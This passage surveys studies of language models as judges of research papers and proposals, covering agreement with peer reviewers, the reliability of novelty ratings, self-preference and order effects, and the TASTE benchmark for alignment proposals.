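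The models also ranked the papers differently, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.66, so the choice of model would change which papers ranked highest. ICLR had not yet made its decisions, so these results do not show which model's rankings were closest to the decisions.

Leysen and colleagues mainly tested whether a paper's statement about its use of AI affects its rating, changing only that statement. Saying that AI had helped with the writing, code or research made no significant difference. Saying that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments lowered the ratings from Jev, Sonnet and Argon, and all six reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. A uniform penalty would not change the ranking if agents wrote all hundred of a laboratory's proposals, but in a mixed pool it could push the agents' proposals below equally good human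 ones.

Another recent test shows that a judge's consistency can be misleading. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, had two models grade each submission four times. GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade all four times to 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. GPT-6-Astra was perfectly consistent in judging whether a submission passed the first two criteria together, but only because it failed every submission.

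### Why the published figures differ so much

Published results run from a correlation of only 0.15 with reviewers' scores to agreement above the human level. A single benchmark can show much of this range. In *PRAIB* (2026), Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues had five models review 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the ICLR papers, alpha was 0.34 among human reviewers, 0.36 for GPT-5 and only 0.14 for DeepSeek-V3. A small model trained on real reviews reached 0.32, so training for the task can matter more than size. However, the papers dated from 2021 to 2025, and some of the models may have seen the public reviews in training.

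The choice of measure can also turn a mediocre judge into an apparently superhuman one. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers compared model scores with human scores on 504 papers from ICLR 2026. Their measure of alignment is

1 − |s − h|

Here s is the score from the model or from one human reviewer, and h is the average score from the paper's other reviewers. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 and the human reviewers scored 0.835.

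This measure favors judges whose scores stay close to the average. Suppose scores are normally distributed with the variances that Arbuzov and colleagues estimate for ICLR 2025, and each paper gets four reviews. A judge that gave every paper the conference's average score, without reading any of them, would then reach about 0.90. A single human reviewer would reach about 0.85, because individual opinions vary and often differ from the average.

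*Style over Substance?* also reports that Claude scored a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 71% of the time, counting ties as half. A judge that gave every paper the same score would get 50%. There is no human figure for comparison, but estimates for ICLR 2026 by Arbuzov and colleagues allow a rough one. If ICLR had accepted the papers with the highest average of four ratings, one additional reviewer would have ranked the accepted paper above the rejected one about 65% of the time. Claude therefore seems at least as good as one more reviewer at predicting these decisions, although it is far from reliable.

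| Study | Judge | Measure | Judge | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, full ensemble | accuracy on decisions | 81.8% | 83.9% |
| Sahu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, best persona | accuracy on decisions | 71.9% | 83.9% |
| *Style over Substance?* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closeness to average score | 0.882 | 0.835 |
| *Style over Substance?* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | accepted paper scored above rejected one | 71% | not reported |
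| Żurawicki and colleagues | GPT-5 | Krippendorff's alpha, ICLR | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Żurawicki and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | Krippendorff's alpha, ICLR | 0.14 | 0.34 |

Measured agreement depends as much on the sample as on the measure. Always predicting rejection would be right for 72.6% of the ICLR 2026 decisions, but for only half of a balanced sample. Pairs can also be easier to judge if researchers choose them from the extremes, as Tong and colleagues did with the ICLR submissions they used to test Scientific Judge.

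Predicting reviewers' scores is different from predicting acceptance decisions. A decision depends on the ratings, the area chair's judgment and how many papers the conference can accept. The ratings also change as reviewers read the author's reply. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two recorded ratings of the same paper was 0.15 before the discussion and 0.33 after it. A study that uses final ratings will therefore report a higher human baseline than one that uses first-round ratings.

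Small changes in the instructions can move the results by several points in either direction. When Sahu and colleagues added ICLR's reviewer guidelines to the prompt, the theorist persona's F1 score, which penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, rose from 67.4 to 69.9, but the score of a persona focused on clear explanation fell from 75.5 to 70.5. Letting the personas read a reply from the simulated author made their decisions worse, with the empiricist's score, for example, falling from 70.7 to 60.4. A judge that makes worse decisions after reading the author's reply would be a poor choice for a process in which agents can argue for their own proposals.

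### What agreement on verdicts hides

Two reviewers can both recommend rejection for unrelated reasons, and one of them may have misread the paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore assessed individual criticisms rather than verdicts. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged in turn whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

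On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of that paper and 36.2% for the worst. The other two models scored slightly above the best human reviewer, but the differences could be due to chance. All three models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, whose criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time, against 86.2% for GPT-5.2. They made up for this by raising more significant points.

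These percentages make the models look somewhat better than they are, because each agent could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers could write as many as they liked. A reviewer who lists only the five most important problems will have a higher success rate than one who adds a dozen smaller ones. In total, the best human reviewers' criticisms received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2's received 259, so an author might reasonably prefer the longer human review. The scientists also agreed on significance in only about 60% of the cases that two of them rated.

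The models repeated one another much more than people did. When comments from two AI reviewers were paired in every possible way, about 21% of the pairs made the same criticism, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together commented on the parts of a paper addressed by 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same point in only 46% of cases. Many of their errors came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of long documents or exaggerating minor problems. The ICML conference paper *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* also reports that AI reviewers agree with one another excessively, and that having a language model rewrite a paper can raise its scores.

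Asking three models is therefore less of a safeguard than asking three people. The weak correlation between the models' ratings of ICLR 2027 papers is consistent with this, because models may identify the same flaws and still rate their seriousness differently.

Review quality has continued to improve. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid academics. GPT-5.5 and former journal editors both judged Claude's reviews to be better. Relative to their length or number of claims, Claude's reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones. But the reviews were meant to help authors revise a draft, and finding the faults in one paper is a different task from deciding which of a hundred papers deserves support.

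### Official use at conferences

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest official trial, in which the AAAI-26 conference gave all 22,977 papers in full review an AI-written review in addition to their human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. The system read each paper in stages, ran code to check calculations, searched the literature and criticised its own draft. It took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper.

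In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated them above the human reviews on six of nine criteria, especially for finding technical errors, but also thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues. Among reviewers and committee members, 49.4% said the AI had missed something a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. Biswas and colleagues did not measure whether the conference accepted better papers as a result.

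*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that the organisers of Agents4Science, a conference for research with AI authors, adjusted the instructions for their AI reviewers until the models' scores tracked those of human reviewers on older ICLR papers. On the conference's new papers, the models' average scores still differed: GPT-5 gave 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. On the 79 papers that human experts also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by 0.91 points on average, and Gemini's by 2.73. The calibration on ICLR papers evidently did not carry over to the new papers, which should worry a laboratory that tunes a judge on old human proposals and then uses it on new ones by agents.

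Other conferences have tested AI as an assistant to human reviewers. At ICML 2026, the organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. However, 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model, so the experiment compared two policies rather than reviewing with and without AI. NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* for 2026 compares unassisted reviewing with two kinds of AI help, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which of the three groups they came from.

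ICLR took a more defensive approach in 2026. It ran two detectors on its reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written. The area chairs were left to judge the quality of those reviews.

### Copying reviewers' mistakes

A judge can agree with reviewers because it recognises good research or because it makes the same mistakes they do. We can write a reviewer's score as q + s + e, where q is the paper's quality, s is an error that most reviewers share and e is the reviewer's private opinion. Averaging many reviews, or training a judge on thousands of them, removes most of e but leaves s. A judge that predicts q + s will agree with reviewers as well as anyone can without knowing e. More reviewers from the same community will not reveal the error, because they share it.

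Agreement between reviewers can rise while the selection of papers gets worse. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR reviewers changing their scores after the first round, mostly by raising low ones. They copied the pattern of real changes but gave the simulated reviewers no new information about the papers. For 2025, the correlation between reviews rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real replies from authors may correct misunderstandings, so ICLR's actual selection may not have become worse.

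Cortes and Lawrence conclude that NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying strong ones. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with citations seven years later, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores were associated with more citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and looking only at accepted papers lowers the correlation. Still, a machine judge trained to imitate these reviewers would be better suited to discarding the weakest of a hundred proposals than to choosing the best five.

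Disagreement among reviewers also gives unusual work a second chance. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. Cortes and Lawrence warn against removing all such variation, because it can prevent reviewers from consistently discriminating against one type of paper. Training a judge to reproduce the consensus would remove much of this variation.

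## Novelty ratings compared with those of experts

A laboratory that wants new directions in alignment research may have a machine judge rate how novel each proposal is, rather than how good it is overall. Chen and colleagues, for example, let agents pursue only the methods that a language model rated novel enough. Agreement with peer reviewers' verdicts can't show whether such ratings are accurate, because reviewers may accept a thorough paper with little new in it, or reject a new idea that its experiments don't support. Several research groups have therefore compared machine judges' novelty ratings with those of experts. The machine judges did poorly in most of these comparisons, but in the newest one GPT-6 Astra agreed with three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

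### Why novelty is hard to judge

A judge can often find a flaw in a proposal's argument by reading the proposal alone, but to decide whether the proposal is novel, it also has to compare it with earlier work. If a literature search finds nothing similar, the idea may be new, or earlier researchers may have used other words for it. For example, a proposal to train models with "epistemic humility gradients" might sound original but turn out to be an ordinary penalty for overconfident answers. Schopf and Färber (2026) point out in *Is this Idea Novel?* that small differences in wording can lead language models to mistake well-established ideas for new ones.

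Researchers also mean different things by novelty. They may call an idea novel because it introduces something nobody has seen before, combines known elements for the first time, or applies them in a new setting. Almost any proposal can qualify as a new combination if the judge describes it in enough detail. Experts can often recognise that two ideas are similar but find it harder to explain what makes an idea new. Their ratings also depend on which papers they know.

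### What authors thought of machine-written hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report by far the largest of the comparisons in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints, 88% of them in biology and medicine, and used a language model to extract each paper's central puzzle, factual background and hypotheses. They discarded any puzzle or background containing a sentence too similar to those hypotheses. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

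Each author received five machine-written hypotheses about their own paper, chosen to differ from one another. After passing a test on the definitions, the authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue it. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

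Few people could know these puzzles better than the authors, but an author's sense of novelty is partly personal. Authors rated a machine's hypothesis as less novel, but more feasible and probable, the more it resembled their own. Only one person, or one team, rated each hypothesis, so the study can't show how closely a second expert would have agreed.

Bao and colleagues gave the same definitions and scale to three machine judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. The web-searching model did best, but none of the three had a correlation above 0.35 with the authors' ratings on any of the qualities tested. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves, a judge with a correlation of 0.35 would pick the hypothesis the authors rated higher from a random pair about 61% of the time.

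The main problem was that the judges compressed their scores, placing nearly every idea in the upper middle of the scale, while the authors rated weak ideas harshly. Explicitly encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

Models judged novelty more accurately when asked to compare hypotheses instead of scoring them. On 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, with both hypotheses in each pair rated by the same scientist, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the more novel one higher only 30% of the time. This is below chance, apparently because the model often gave both hypotheses the same score, which counted as a wrong answer. It was right 53% of the time when asked directly which hypothesis was more novel, and o4-mini Deep Research was right 61% of the time. But the models' answers changed when the researchers rephrased the question in a logically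 equivalent way.

Measures of novelty that take less compute did no better. Some count the word sequences in a hypothesis that are missing from the background text, and others measure how improbable the wording is under a language model. All of them performed near chance, as one would expect if unfamiliar phrasing and new ideas are different things.

### A small model trained on experts' preferences

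The authors' ratings were not random, however. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. The model gives each hypothesis a score r, and training fits the scores to the formula

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

An additional term widens the gap between the scores when the scientist's ratings were far apart. When tested on scientists whose ratings it had not seen, a version trained only on biology picked the more novel hypothesis 69% of the time. Versions for medicine, social science and chemistry reached 67%, 64% and 60%, and a single model for all four fields reached 62% to 63%. Training therefore gave a clear advantage in biology, which had the most data, but the general model barely beat the 61% that o4-mini Deep Research achieved by direct comparison.

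Bao and colleagues compare these results with a human agreement rate, also 61%, from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. It measures how often two independent sets of reviewers preferred the same one of two papers. This is a poor human baseline for the task because the reviewers were judging finished papers, not the novelty of short hypotheses. Different papers also had different reviewers, so a harsh reviewer could make a good paper look worse than a mediocre one. The trained model's test was easier because the same scientist had rated both hypotheses in every pair.

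A judge trained only on novelty slightly favoured hypotheses that scientists thought would be harder to test, which a laboratory might not want. It picked the more feasible of two hypotheses only 41% to 49% of the time. Training one model on novelty, feasibility and probability together avoided this without making its novelty judgments much worse.

### Novelty and willingness to pursue an idea

Novelty had a fairly small effect on whether the scientists wanted to pursue a hypothesis. Bao and colleagues compared each scientist's five ratings with one another and found that one extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness, compared with 0.12 for novelty and 0.13 for feasibility. At these rates, a hypothesis would need about two and a half extra points of novelty to make up for being one point less probable. The preference for probable hypotheses was strongest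 in biology and medicine, where failed experiments can be expensive.

The most-cited scientists were less willing than other scientists to pursue the machines' hypotheses, even when they rated the hypotheses just as highly. The scores of a judge trained to predict willingness would therefore reflect the experts' caution and their attitude to machines as well as their view of the ideas. How conference reviewers treat novel work is a separate question, because they don't have to spend their own time on the ideas they approve.

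The models also rarely predicted that an effect would be absent. Human authors did so in 0.8% of the papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had made such a prediction, no model made one. In alignment research, such a hypothesis might be that a popular monitoring method does nothing to reduce deception. A judge can't select a proposal of this kind if the agents never write it. The newer reasoning models did, however, produce hypotheses as diverse as those of the human authors.

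These results have two important limits: the three judges date from 2025 and are well behind current models, and the authors knew that machines had written the hypotheses. That knowledge makes the absolute ratings and the authors' willingness to pursue the hypotheses harder to interpret, though it would not change the ranking of the five if it lowered all of an author's ratings equally.

### Judges that prefer machine-written ideas

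Bao and colleagues also asked two of the judges to rate the authors' own hypotheses. DeepSeek R1 gave the mach. hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the authors' 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The authors had rated only the machine-written hypotheses, so no expert judged which set was more novel. Some of the difference could come from the study's design, because authors write an introduction to lead up to their own hypothesis, which may then seem less surprising to a judge who has just read the background.

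*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) provides the missing expert verdicts for research questions. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that language models reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. Six models read the earlier work that had influenced each paper and wrote five questions of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then scored all the questions for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature.

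For each of 50 papers, two experts compared the paper's question with the best of GPT-5.5's five questions, without knowing which was which. They judged only how non-obvious the questions were. The experts and the machine judges reached opposite verdicts.

| | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
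| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The authors' questions were a demanding standard because they came from published papers among the most cited 10% in their subfields. GPT-5.5 had the advantage of five attempts. Picking the best-scoring one favours questions that a judge happens to overrate, which may explain part of the gap between the judges' and the experts' ratings.

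The two experts gave the same verdict on 60% of the questions, only modestly more than the 49% or so expected by chance given their overall preferences. Expert 1 and Gemini agreed on 22%, compared with about 18% expected by chance. So people and machines disagree mostly because they generally prefer different sources. The sample is too small to show much about whether the judges could pick out the best questions from a single source.

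A uniform preference for the way machines write changes the ranking only when a laboratory's proposals come from both people and agents, as does the penalty that Leysen and colleagues found for papers stating that AI had done everything. The preference would move the researchers' proposals down the list, and removing statements about AI's role would not correct it.

Side-by-side comparison strengthened the judges' preference for GPT-5.5's questions. Both judges rated its best question as less obvious than the authors' for 27% of the papers when they scored each question separately, and for 49% when they saw the questions together. Direct comparison helped the judges in Bao and colleagues' study, but every hypothesis in those pairs came from a machine.

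The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to its source papers. When the judges were asked about this directly, Gemini rated the authors' question as less tied to its sources in 82% of the 50 cases, and DeepSeek did so in 90%. Sinhahajari and colleagues suggest that the judges' novelty scores miss narrowness, and note that these new verdicts matched Expert 1's verdicts on non-obviousness 72% to 76% of the time. But always choosing the authors' question would have matched Expert 1 in 78% of cases. Asking about narrowness brought the judges' overall preference into line with the experts', but did not show that the judges could identify which individual questions the experts would prefer.

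Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote a new set of questions from a less restrictive prompt. It rated these as broader than its earlier questions but less original, with an average originality score of 1.90 out of 3, compared with 2.39 for the earlier set. It seems to have treated specific detail as a sign of originality. If a laboratory used such scores to train a model, the model could produce increasingly detailed variations on existing papers.

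### Good reasons with inaccurate scores

A judge's explanation can be much better than its score. Schopf and Färber built their benchmark, RINoBench, from ICLR papers from 2022 and 2023, when reviewers scored technical and empirical novelty separately. They kept only papers whose reviewers differed by at most one point on these scores, then sorted the average scores into five levels, from "not novel" to "highly innovative and novel". After further checks, 1,381 papers remained. A language model summarized each paper's problem, objective and approach. The judge received this summary and the titles and abstracts of an average of about 25 related papers, and had to give a score and a reason for it.

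GPT-5's reasons were close to those of the human reviewers, covering about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new. Fewer than 1% of GPT-5's points lacked support in the material it had read.

Schopf and Färber scored seven models' novelty ratings using macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms at each of the five levels and then averages the levels equally. GPT-5 did best with 17.2 out of 100, slightly below the score of about 18 expected from choosing levels at random. None of the models correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas at the lowest level. They mostly answered 3 or 4, and their ratings were off by 0.93 to 1.04 points on average. Rating every idea a 3 would have reduced the average error to 0.86.

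These measures penalise a lenient judge even if it ranks the ideas well. The labels may also exaggerate the leniency. RINoBench defines its lowest level as "All aspects already exist in prior work", but it assigned ideas to that level by their average reviewer scores, and the reviewers never chose that wording. A judge that took the definition literally would rarely apply it to a conference paper. Schopf and Färber therefore show that a laboratory can't use the models' scores as they stand, for example by rejecting everything below 3, but they don't show that the models' rankings are useless.

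The good explanations suggest that models would be safer as advisers. A model could list the closest earlier papers and describe what the proposal adds to each, and the researcher could decide whether the differences matter. Finding the relevant comparisons takes most of the reading time, and models seem better at this than at judging how much the differences matter.

### A newer judge that matches the experts

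The strongest contrary evidence comes from *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a database that condenses 256,227 AI papers into short statements of findings and open problems. Agents use these statements to come up with research ideas. Liu and colleagues used language models to compare their system with others, so they checked the models' judgments against those of three human experts.

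The experts scored 72 ideas, one from each of six idea-generating systems in each of 12 areas of AI research. They did not know which system had produced which idea. They rated contribution, importance, soundness, proposal quality and two kinds of novelty: whether the idea offers a new way of thinking, and what it adds to the existing literature.

Averaged over these six qualities, the correlation between experts was 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's correlation with the experts was 0.59, and it agreed with them as well as they agreed with each other on every quality except soundness. Stronger judges did better, and the weakest of the five, Qwen3.8-27B, had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts. A judge with a correlation of 0.59 orders about 70% of random pairs correctly.

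With only 72 ideas, the difference between 0.59 and 0.57 could easily be chance. A measured correlation of 0.59 on a single quality is compatible with a true value from about 0.42 to 0.72. The comparison may also favor the model. In a smaller check with three doctoral students and 20 ideas, *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) compares the judge with the students' average rating, but compares the students with one another. Averages contain less noise than individual ratings, which raises the judge's correlation. If Liu and colleagues did the same, GPT-6 Astra's 0.59 should be compared with the correlation between a fourth expert and the average of the other three, which would be about 0.67.

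The ideas also kept the format of the systems that produced them. Some systems write concise cards and others write longer proposals, so the experts and the model may have agreed partly because they liked the same kind of presentation. Liu and colleagues show that presentation affects the judges' scores. When agents expanded their short cards into detailed plans without changing the central idea, soundness scores rose, from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5 for one version of the system, and literature novelty scores rose by two to three points out of 100. The agents could look up more papers while expanding the cards, so length may not explain the whole increase.

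GPT-6 Astra wrote all 72 ideas, so this test could not detect a preference for machine-written ideas or for the model's own. Another comparison in the paper suggests that judges favour their own model's work, at least on soundness. The researchers ran the same system once with GPT-6 Astra and once with Claude Opus 5.5, and had both models judge the results. GPT-6 Astra gave its own ideas 3.93 for soundness and Claude's 3.28. Claude gave its own ideas 3.87 and GPT-6 Astra's 3.65. At least one judge must be wrong about which set is sounder. On conceptual novelty, GPT-6 Astra rated the two sets almost equally, and Claude rated its own only 0.13 points higher.

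### Why the results differ

Stronger models probably explain part of the improvement. All five judges in Liu and colleagues' study rated the same ideas, so different samples can't explain the rise from 0.43 to 0.59. The small model that Bao and colleagues trained also supports this explanation. It reached 69% in biology, which shows that the authors' ratings contained a pattern that the prompted judges of 2025 had missed. A better judge might find that pattern without special training.

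*LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a steeper improvement when judges compared summaries of 269 pairs of conference papers on similar topics. GPT-4o picked the paper with the higher overall review score 55% of the time, and GPT-5 picked it 82% of the time. GPT-5's result is surprisingly high, because if each paper had four reviews whose final ratings correlated at 0.33, as at ICLR 2025, even a judge that knew exactly what the reviewers agreed on would get only about 80% of random pairs right. The test pairs may have been unusually easy to rank, or GPT-5 may have seen the public reviews in training. Wang and colleagues also did not check their novelty scores against experts.

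Better context seems to explain less. The judges in RINoBench received the relevant literature and still gave inaccurate scores, and o4-mini Deep Research did not exceed 0.35 even with web search. But GPT-6 Astra matched the experts' level of agreement on conceptual novelty without any retrieved papers. The right papers must sometimes help, because a judge can't otherwise detect that an obscure idea already exists. But experts who rate 72 ideas may miss the same papers, and a comparison with their ratings would then not penalize a judge for missing them too.

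*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tests six judge models and reports that small changes to the prompt cause large swings in accuracy, especially when the ideas include machine-written ones. One judge was relatively steady on human ideas but collapsed on machine-written ones. The calibration of the AI reviewers at Agents4Science similarly failed to carry over.

The samples differ in a way that no improvement in the judges can correct for.

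| Study | Ideas the experts judged | Best judge's agreement with experts | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | machine-written | correlation of at most 0.35 | not measured on these ideas |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | one human and one machine question per pair | same verdict on 22% to 40% of pairs | same verdict on 60% |
| Schopf and Färber | human-written | wrong by 0.93 points on average | at most one point apart, by selection |
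| Liu and colleagues | machine-written | correlation of 0.59 | correlation of 0.57 |

Machine judges most clearly reversed experts' judgments when human and machine ideas were compared directly, and agreed with experts most when one model had written all the ideas. The same judge could do both. GPT-6 Astra, for example, might rank its own ideas much as experts would and still place most of them above better human ones. To find out, researchers would have to mix human and machine proposals, rewrite them all in one format, and ask experts to rate them without knowing their origin.

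Until somebody runs that test, a laboratory has some reason to let a current model sort its agents' proposals by novelty, but little reason to let it compare them with its researchers' own proposals. The laboratory would also need a separate check on soundness, because GPT-6 Astra fell short of the experts there and a fuller description can raise a proposal's soundness score. None of these studies focused on alignment proposals, and the evidence on those comes mainly from TASTE.

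## Judging proposals for alignment research

TASTE tests whether language models prefer the same alignment proposals as experienced researchers do. Baig and colleagues found that the best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, and they estimate that another researcher would do so in 77%. This is the most direct evidence on whether a machine judge could sort a laboratory's hundred proposals, but it rests on only 92 pairs, left after several rounds of selection.

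### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

The benchmark started from 93 real proposals for the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which one or two people spend four months on an empirical safety project. Full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation) and the UK's AI Security Institute had written them. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and inferred questions that might have prompted it, such as why defences against malicious instructions score well on benchmarks and then fail against new attacks. The model wrote 80 new proposals for each question and graded them over several rounds. An agent then picked three per question, with people advising it on diversity. This produced 135 proposals, each a little under 300 words long, for 45 questions.

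The selection probably made the test harder for machine judges. Opus 4.6 had already removed the proposals it judged weakest, so the rest would differ mainly in ways it had missed or given little weight. TastyBench had a similar problem after dropping papers with few citations. The grading also favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones. Baig and colleagues think this raised the proposals' quality but made them less novel.

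Ten alignment researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, then scored the proposals. Four researchers worked on each question, with about six minutes per proposal. The scale ran from 1, for a typical language-model idea, to 5, for one a full-time alignment researcher might put forward. Only 20 of the 1,071 scores were 5s. The researchers were instructed to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, and not to mark it down if it was somewhat too big for four months.

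The researchers hardly agreed when working alone. When one preferred one of two proposals for the same question, another shared that preference 53% of the time. The four researchers then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its differences, taking an hour for every five questions, and then revised its scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion, so a compromise between partners could not inflate the agreement.

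Discussion alone did not help. Agreement afterwards was 49%, and it reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with "strong" confidence after the discussion. For preferences held with strong confidence before the discussion, agreement was 59%. The difference between 59% and 68% could be chance, because the 68% is based on only about 60 comparisons.

Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements from the researchers' discussions by their main cause. About a third came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing about earlier work. Another 44% came from different expectations about how a technique or a model would behave, or from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. A conversation can correct a misreading, but if two experts expect different results from an experiment, there may be no shared verdict for a machine judge to predict.

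For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher had strong confidence in both judgments after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The two proposals answered the same question in 18 pairs and different questions in the other 74.

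Often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues estimated the human baseline by drawing a score for each proposal from people outside the original discussion and checking whether the same proposal came out ahead. Excluding ties, it did so 77% of the time, over 85 pairs. That figure depends on which pairs the cap removes, and other choices would have put it between 70% and 82%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they report 83% agreement.

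These figures are all for clear-cut pairs. On unfiltered pairs, which are closer to what a laboratory would face, the researchers did barely better than chance.

### The margin of error

A model that guessed on 92 independent pairs would score 50% on average, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.10

or ten percentage points either way. The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, almost exactly the range one would expect from guessing, and their average was 52%. Fable 5 is at the upper edge. If 19 programs guessed independently, the best of them would do as well as Fable 5 about half the time.

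Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved with effort in both formats. But the ranking of the models means little. Fable 5 beat Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 59%, by about one pair. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest general models at the time, scored 51% and 48%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%.

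The human baseline is uncertain too. With 85 pairs, its margin of error is about nine points, so the 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 31 points. Even that range assumes the pairs are independent, but four proposals appear in ten pairs each, making up 40 of the 92, so a model that misjudges one of them can lose up to eleven percentage points. Without those four proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero with 52 pairs.

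The instructions also changed the results. In the main test, models had to predict how a particular researcher had scored the proposals, without seeing any of that person's other scores. When Baig and colleagues instead asked the models for their own judgment, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Fable 5 stayed at 60%. Under those instructions, Opus 5 would have tied for first with Haiku 4.5.

The correct answers also come mostly from two researchers, so they don't represent the field. One researcher supplied the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs and the other for 27, although other people's scores supported most of these choices. If the benchmark measured a quality that all experts recognize, a good judge should do much better on pairs where the other researchers agreed with the answer. Fable 5 scored 64% on those pairs and 56% on pairs where the others disagreed with the answer. Kimi K3 scored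 57% and 56%.

Giving the models examples of researchers' past scores and comments had mixed effects. Kimi K3 reached 66% with both the examples and the scoring instructions, the highest result on the benchmark, while Opus 5 fell to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they were learning individual researchers' scoring habits. One explanation described a researcher as usually giving 3s, disliking projects built on synthetic data and saving 4s for security tests on real systems. A laboratory that trained its judge on such labels might get a model that is good at imitating one researcher's scores.

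### Answers that depend on order and on the question

Many models changed their answers when Baig and colleagues swapped the two proposals. Each model gave a probability that the first proposal was the researcher's choice. Swapping the proposals moved this probability by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen3.7-Max, 24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 4 for Fable 5. Qwen3.7-Max's answers also moved by 16 points when the researchers asked again in the same order, so part of this instability is unrelated to position. Models whose answers depended more on order tended to score worse (a correlation of −0.46 across the models), even though the benchmark averages over both orders.

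The other weakness appeared when both proposals answered the same question. The table shows accuracy for the five models that Baig and colleagues examined most closely.

| Model | Different questions, shown | Different questions, hidden | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 61% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 66% | 65% | 33% | 53% |
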